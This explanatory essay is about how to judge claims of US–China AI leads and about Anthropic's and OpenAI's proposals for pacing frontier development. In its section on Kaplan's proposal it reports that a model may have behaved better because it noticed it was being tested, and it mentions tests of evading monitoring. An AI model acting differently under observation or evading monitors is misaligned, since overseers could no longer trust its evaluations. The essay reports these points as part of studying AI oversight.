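A ranking isn't enough to show who is ahead in the market, either. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in the week of Kimi K3's release, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, all came from Chinese companies, but none came from Kimi's developer, Moonshot. Most office work doesn't require the best model, and prices differ widely. Gordon lists $50 for a million tokens of output from Claude Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4. A company can lead in sales without being near the top of any index.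 Countries do compete for sales, but leading in them isn't evidence of who could build the most dangerous weapon.

The slowdown question is the hardest because it depends on capabilities rivals haven't shown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making AI safe enough would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, it hardly matters whether the lead is three months or nine, since neither is enough without an international agreement. The exact figure matters much more if two extra months of safety work would make a large difference.

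### How to read a new claim

A claim about who is ahead is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. Six details are usually enough to judge how far to trust the claim.

The domain matters most when judging who is ahead. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 got strong benchmark results, and Axios cited the contrast as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks didn't test dangerous hacking, so they couldn't show that Amodei's estimate was wrong. Later cyber tests were better evidence, though they gave conflicting estimates of the lag.

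An estimate of the gap between developers or countries should include both its unit and how it was measured. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says that China went from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind, but names no measure for either figure. If the figures came from different measures, the switch could explain some or all of the change. Gaps in points also need care because points on an AI scale, unlike degrees Celsius, aren't all the same size (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*).

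A reader should also look for the models' release dates and for an uncertainty interval around the estimated lag. Two models tested in the same week may have been released months apart, and an estimated lag of five months with an interval of three to ten months is consistent with most accounts of the race.

It matters who chose the tests and when. A developer that picks its benchmarks after seeing the scores can almost always find some on which its model does well. A government can do the same unless it commits to its tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

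Finally, anyone who claims that one developer is ahead should say whether the models were tested with safeguards on or off. Tests with safeguards off, like those by UK AISI and CAISI, are suitable for comparing the models' abilities, but not for comparing how much help a criminal could get from the versions on sale.

The headline "China just erased America's AI lead" does badly on most of these checks:

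| Detail | What Axios gave |
|---|---|
| Domain | Votes on front-end code and on text answers |
| Unit | Rank, set beside an earlier lag of eight months |
| Date | One day after Kimi K3's release |
| Interval | None |
| Who chose the tests | Arena's users, who wrote the prompts and judged the answers |
| Safeguards | Not stated |

Comparing the article's two figures doesn't show how fast China was catching up, although the article implies that an eight-month lead had vanished since April. The eight-month figure came from CAISI's set of nine benchmarks and described DeepSeek's model, while the new result came from votes and described Moonshot's. The article also compared only models that the public could use.

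An accurate headline would have been "Users like a Chinese model's website code better than any American model's". That would still have been important news for investors. The broader claim also had some support. Composite indexes put Kimi K3 between one and six months behind the frontier, closer than CAISI had put DeepSeek's model. America's lead in released general-purpose models had probably shrunk, but it hadn't disappeared, and its lead in building exploits was still large.

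### Anthropic's proposal for pacing the frontier

In late 2026 the two leading American companies began publishing figures relevant to slowing AI development. Both were looking for a measure that could trigger limits on development, which they call pacing.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made the first proposal. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and favours a measure called pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

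loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct one. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of loss that they won't go below until they can understand and monitor their models better.

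The loss doesn't saturate as a benchmark does, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. But it doesn't allow a simple comparison between companies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's own code, and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between those numbers doesn't show which company is ahead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which by itself lowers the loss per token.

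Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 机器之心's Chinese news report on the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures.

The most serious drawback is that the loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining, above all from reinforcement learning. Anthropic gave OpenAI's older models scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

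| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. The relation between pretraining loss and capability scores also changes over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. The rise in capability scores had not sped up nearly as much.

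Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a finished model look worse is harder, because a company must either sell a weaker product or lie about it. That is true of released models, but a company has much less to lose by under-testing a model it doesn't release.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining might push companies into heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. The evidence comes from automated alignment tests on four Claude models, in which scores for bad behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This evidence is weak because all four models come from one company, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice it was being tested, so it may simply have behaved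 better under observation.

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add other measures: a general capability score for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test the company's unreleased models. The company would also have to wait some days before using a new model for research on more capable AI.

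Kaplan's published figures show why access to unreleased models matters. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index, 3 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, nearly 7 points above Fable 5.2. The gap between Anthropic's released and internal models was therefore more than twice the gap between the two companies' released models. OpenAI also had an unreleased model, with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic didn't know its capability score. The comparison of released models may also overstate Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic ran its own model with the best internal settings and OpenAI's model with the public settings.

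### Objections to the proposal

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) answered some of Kaplan's points two days before Kaplan made them, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They accept that a limit on loss is incomplete and that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be very capable and still have infinite perplexity. But they expect auditors to notice crude tricks, and they argue that an incomplete limit can be extended later. On this view, if the limit doesn't cover reinforcement learning, regulators should add a second limit rather than reject the first. That seems right unless the first limit makes reinforcement learning more dangerous, which Kaplan fears but hasn't yet shown.

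Their own main worry about both proposals is that unused discoveries will pile up if companies stop training stronger models but keep finding better methods. Someone could steal these discoveries, or a company could abandon the agreement and use them to catch up with the old trend very quickly. The measured gap between a careful developer and a reckless one might then look stable for months and disappear in weeks.

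Waiting periods may also achieve less than they seem to. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days for legislation, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day period by about two weeks. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but a delay of weeks is short compared with most estimates of the lag between countries.

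Secrecy also makes it harder to tell who is ahead. Anthropic said that it redacted key evidence from METR's assessment because the details could help other developers move faster. Pachocki likewise admits that publishing OpenAI's loss gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. In the race models, rivals who learn that they are close may cut corners, but nobody can trust an agreement to slow down without a way to check it. Embedded evaluators are a sensible compromise because they can confirm that a company is keeping to a limit without revealing to its rivals how close the race is.

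Kaplan's general capability score would also be a poor guide to misuse risk, such as whose models could do most to help a terrorist. It suits Kaplan's purpose, which is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

### Whether decisions need one number

Some officials will object that this is impractical, because a law needs a threshold and a minister with ten minutes can't read six evaluations. A better objection is that when there are many measures, each side can quote the one it likes, as Sacks and Lutnick did. A single number that everyone has agreed on in advance is harder to abuse.

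A single number also fails when what it stands for changes. 机器之心 notes that safety laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan and a colleague disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this undermines international agreements based on monitoring computing power. A reply points out that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the largest ones may still have used more. Either way, the threshold no longer reliably separates the most capable models from the rest.

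Averages can also hide dangerous abilities. Suppose one model scores 95 on hacking and 25 on biology, and another scores 60 on both. Their averages are the same, but only the first may be able to hack into a bank's systems. A rule that requires extra precautions if any one score passes its limit would cover the first model, and the minister would still get a simple yes or no. Each limit has to use a test suited to its domain, and the government has to choose the tests before it sees the results.

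Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, names two things to watch in 2027: how much of the work AI does in building new models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Neither can be expressed as a position in a ranking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking both, along with how companies divide their computing power.

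An official who needs a single number should use the one that measures what matters for the decision, along with its uncertainty interval. For a deadline on fixing software vulnerabilities, that number is how far open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber capabilities. For a subsidy meant to help domestic companies sell more, it might well be an overall index. Some decisions barely depend on the number. For example, a hospital that takes a year to install a security update is too slow whether open-weight models are three, six or nine months behind.
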